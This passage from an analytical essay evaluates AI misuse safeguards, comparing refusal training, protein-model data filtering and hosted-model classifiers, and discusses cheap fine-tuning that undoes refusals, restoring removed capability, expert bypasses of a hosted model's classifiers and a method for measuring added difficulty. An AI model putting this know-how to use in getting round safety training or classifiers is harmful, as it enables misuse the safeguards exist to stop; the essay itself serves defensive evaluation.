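Their criticism of existing tests is more persuasive. None of the standard unlearning benchmarks they reviewed tests a model against an attacker who has its weights, knows which method the developer used and adapts to it. In one experiment they describe, researchers with full access to an unlearned model raised its biology score to 64.7 percent, slightly above the 64.4 percent it scored before unlearning. A developer who had tested that model only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

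### A checklist for security theater

Roger Johnston led a team at Argonne National Laboratory that looked for weaknesses in physical security devices and nuclear safeguards. His *How to Spot Security Theater* (2010) lists 26 warning signs, including great urgency, promoters with a conflict of interest, no clearly defined adversary, words such as "tamper-proof", and a lack of scrutiny by outsiders who think like hackers. If at least a third of the signs (nine or more) reasonably apply, Johnston considers the measure likely to be theater.

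The one-third rule makes it too easy to condemn serious work on hard problems. A critic could find nine of the signs in the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5. The company was in a hurry to restore the model, badly wanted the safeguards to work, had put a lot of effort into them and had a financial interest in the result. Its engineers built several layers, aimed at attacks through software, and then added a new classifier to the existing ones. Anthropic also conceded that complete protection is probably impossible. The testers' failure to find a universal bypass is much better evidence of whether the classifiers work than the nine signs are.

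The rule can also miss a weak measure. Researchers who filter a protein model, name a specific threat, don't boast and publish the filter's weaknesses would show few of the signs, but an attacker might still undo their work easily. The list mostly describes how a measure's developers behave, which is only indirect evidence of what an attacker can do.

Johnston accepts that critical analysis is the best way to identify theater and offers the list as an easier substitute. In a later version for Security Magazine, Johnston and Jon Warner ask 33 questions worth up to 100 points and joke that the survey is about as scientific as a quiz in a teen magazine. The weighting is an improvement. The highest penalty, 7 points, is for attacking people emotionally when they raise doubts. Refusing to let outsiders examine a measure scores 6 points, relying heavily on long-term secrets 4, and having no defined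 adversary 3.

Neither version comes with figures on how often its verdicts are right. A high score is a good reason to examine a measure closely, but it can't replace the examination.

Johnston thinks theater can be useful when it discourages attackers for a while or reassures the public while engineers develop something better. It becomes a problem when people mistake it for real security or prefer it because it is easier.

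### Three measures judged

The table applies the seven criteria to three measures and adds a verdict on each.

| | Refusal training on an open-weight model | Data filtering in an open-weight protein model | Classifiers and vetted access on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and boundary | Harmful requests; the weights | Help with designing a dangerous virus; the weights | Misuse by unapproved customers; the service |
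| What remains | The whole capability | Much less for retroviruses, nearly as much for influenza | The whole capability, behind controls |
| Restoration cost | A few dollars of computing for a small model | Less than $80 of computing | Hours of expert work for each bypass, and more after each repair |
| Known design | Fails | Gives no protection, since most of the missing sequences are public | Holds in part, though expert testers still get through |
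| Other routes | Altered copies, free to download | Other protein models | Open-weight models, about 4 to 7 months behind on cyberattacks |
| Cost to legitimate users | Some wrong refusals | Very little outside virology | Wrong refusals, less privacy, possible loss of service |
| Outside checking | Anyone can test the weights | Researchers can test the weights, and have tested the method | Government and private testers, with access that the developer controls |
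| Whom it stops | People who won't look for an altered copy | People who can't retrain a model or use another one | Most novices and some small groups |
| Verdict | A useful default, but no defence against deliberate misuse | Real removal, weak protection | Substantive, as long as the weights stay secret and the developer keeps repairing |

Refusal training on an open-weight model fails as a safety measure because it costs too little to undo. Maiwald and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training can undo such treatments at negligible expense. At half a cent per step, the rate for a language model with 6.9 billion weights, 300 steps cost $1.50. If cost rises in proportion to size, the same training would cost about $150 for a model 100 times larger. Once someone has shared an altered copy, the cost to anyone else is close to zero, so the measure doesn't stop a determined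 user.

Developers should keep refusal training to prevent accidents and casual misuse, but they shouldn't cite it as a reason to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Filtering a protein model removes real capability, but that capability is easy to restore. In the largest model, the restored version performed practically the same as the unfiltered one, even after the researchers trained both further on laboratory measurements. On tests with viral proteins that neither had seen, their average correlations differed by no more than 0.001. Many attackers wouldn't need to restore anything because they could use a different model. Maiwald and colleagues note that the ESM-2 design they filtered does relatively poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models, and developers usually release such models openly.

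The filter is nevertheless worth adopting, because it barely hinders researchers outside virology. It could also be strengthened by controlling access to dangerous data, which Maiwald and colleagues suggest because the filtered models mostly failed to infer the missing virus families from the others. If the sequences of a newly discovered pathogen never became public, an attacker would have to obtain them before retraining, and R could be far above $80. This would not help with sequences already in public databases. It might also fail on other designs, such as protein models that look up related sequences while they run, because a user could supply the missing ones. The study tested only one design and trained each model once.

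Classifiers with vetted access do best of the three, although the hosted model still has its full capability. A novice who gets past the controls can lose their account at any time, and the bypass may stop working within days. A small skilled team will get further, especially if the developer is slow to detect them. A state that steals the weights avoids the controls.

Failures of these controls need the same scrutiny as the controls themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. For that task, A was already close to zero. Anthropic has since set up a team to watch for reported bypasses around the clock, which should reduce how long the next one keeps working.

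Users of a hosted model also depend on decisions they can't influence. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), a Greek news report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who calls access to such models conditional infrastructure. Gogia points out that using several cloud companies doesn't protect a business if a government restricts the model's developer. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from its users in this way.

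Outside checking was better here than for most safeguards, but it wasn't fully independent. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and could add $20 billion. An investor that reports an embarrassing flaw is more believable because it is acting against its own interest, but the public can't count on investors to do this every time.

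A good result for one company's service doesn't show that another's is equally well protected. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the AI Security Institute found protection still varies across companies.

### Does only removal count?

Some people would reject the third verdict because the capability is still there, and they have a serious argument. A capability that has been removed needs no safeguards, and a thief who steals the weights doesn't get it. Its absence also doesn't depend on the developer staying alert for years, whereas a company that conceals a capability may later lose interest, cut its security budget or go bankrupt.

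But this argument compares perfect removal with imperfect concealment. For someone without access to the weights, using a capability concealed in a well-guarded hosted model can be much harder than restoring the capability removed from the protein models was.

Counting only removal as success makes more sense for open-weight models, which lose most other controls once people download them, and for a hosted model whose developer expects a state to steal it. Even then, the developer has to ask what resources someone would need to restore the capability.

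### Is any added difficulty enough?

The opposite mistake is to approve a measure because it makes misuse harder. The argument that every obstacle stops somebody and that small obstacles add up can justify adding a measure that doesn't burden users. But it can't justify releasing a dangerous model, because the attackers who matter may hardly be slowed by the obstacle.

Clymer and colleagues offer a way to tell whether a safeguard adds enough difficulty. The developer estimates how a novice's chance of causing serious harm grows with the time spent on the attempt, how much time novices are willing to spend, and how much of it the safeguards would use up. In a simplified form,

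P_guarded(t) = P_unguarded(t − e)

where t is the total time the novice spends, e is the time lost to the safeguards, and each P is the chance of success with the model's help.

Suppose a novice will work for 100 days. The chance of success is 1 percent without AI and 5 percent with an unguarded model, so the model adds 4 percentage points. If safeguards use up 40 of those days, leaving 60 with the model's help, the chance falls to 3 percent and the model's contribution is halved to 2 points. If they use up only one day, the contribution stays close to 4 points, even though misuse is harder.

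To estimate e, the developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and records how many harmful requests they complete in a given time. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it instead tells the tester and adds to their total the time a banned user would need to get a new account. Another group measures that time. If a novice would lose five accounts and take three days to replace each, e rises by 15 days.

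The developer also has to know the price of bypasses. In the plan Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer buys bypasses on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might pay. If a bypass that took an expert 100 hours to find sells for $500, R falls to about $500 for every buyer.

The developer sets the highest acceptable risk in advance, then compares the estimated risk with that limit. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer a month to respond to trouble, so the estimate has to cover the month ahead. A model that is safe today but likely to exceed the limit in two weeks fails this test.

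The method's weakness is its inputs. Nobody has a large sample of novices attempting mass harm, so the success rates come partly from surveys of experts, who could be wrong by a factor of ten. In the example, if the unguarded model raised the chance of success to 41 percent instead of 5 percent, safeguards that halved its contribution would still leave it adding 20 points. A developer who uses the method should publish a range of estimates and show whether the decision changes across that range. Even with poor inputs, the method is a better basis for approving a safeguard than testers finding it annoying.

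### When defenders need the capability

Removing a dangerous capability can be the worse choice even if it works perfectly. If Anthropic had removed the ability to find software flaws from the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it would have had nothing comparable to offer the defenders in Project Glasswing.

Suppose such a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have an equally good open-weight model in five months. If defenders use the developer's model to find and repair 800 of the flaws before then, attackers will find the remaining 200. If the developer instead removes the skill and defenders have no other way to find the flaws, attackers will find all 1,000. Concealment gives the better result here even though the capability eventually spreads.

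The advantage depends on how many flaws defenders repair before attackers exploit them. If thieves copy the weights in the first week, attackers can start almost as early as defenders. If companies take a year to install the repairs, they waste much of the five-month head start. A developer that chooses concealment for this reason should give access first to the organisations that can repair the most widely used software, and check that they repair it.

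Removing dangerous knowledge could also make a model worse at avoiding the danger. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise similar flaws in new situations. Programmers who use it to write software could then publish more vulnerable code. Barez and colleagues give no measurements of this effect, but a developer could test for it by counting the flaws in programs the model writes before and after the removal.

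The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats stronger public defences, such as better-protected infrastructure, as another way to make a model's release safe. Controlled access to a capable model can help build those defences in cybersecurity, where fixing a flaw may take only days. This argument for access is weaker for detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, because few defenders need that knowledge from a general chatbot. A developer therefore loses much less by removing it.
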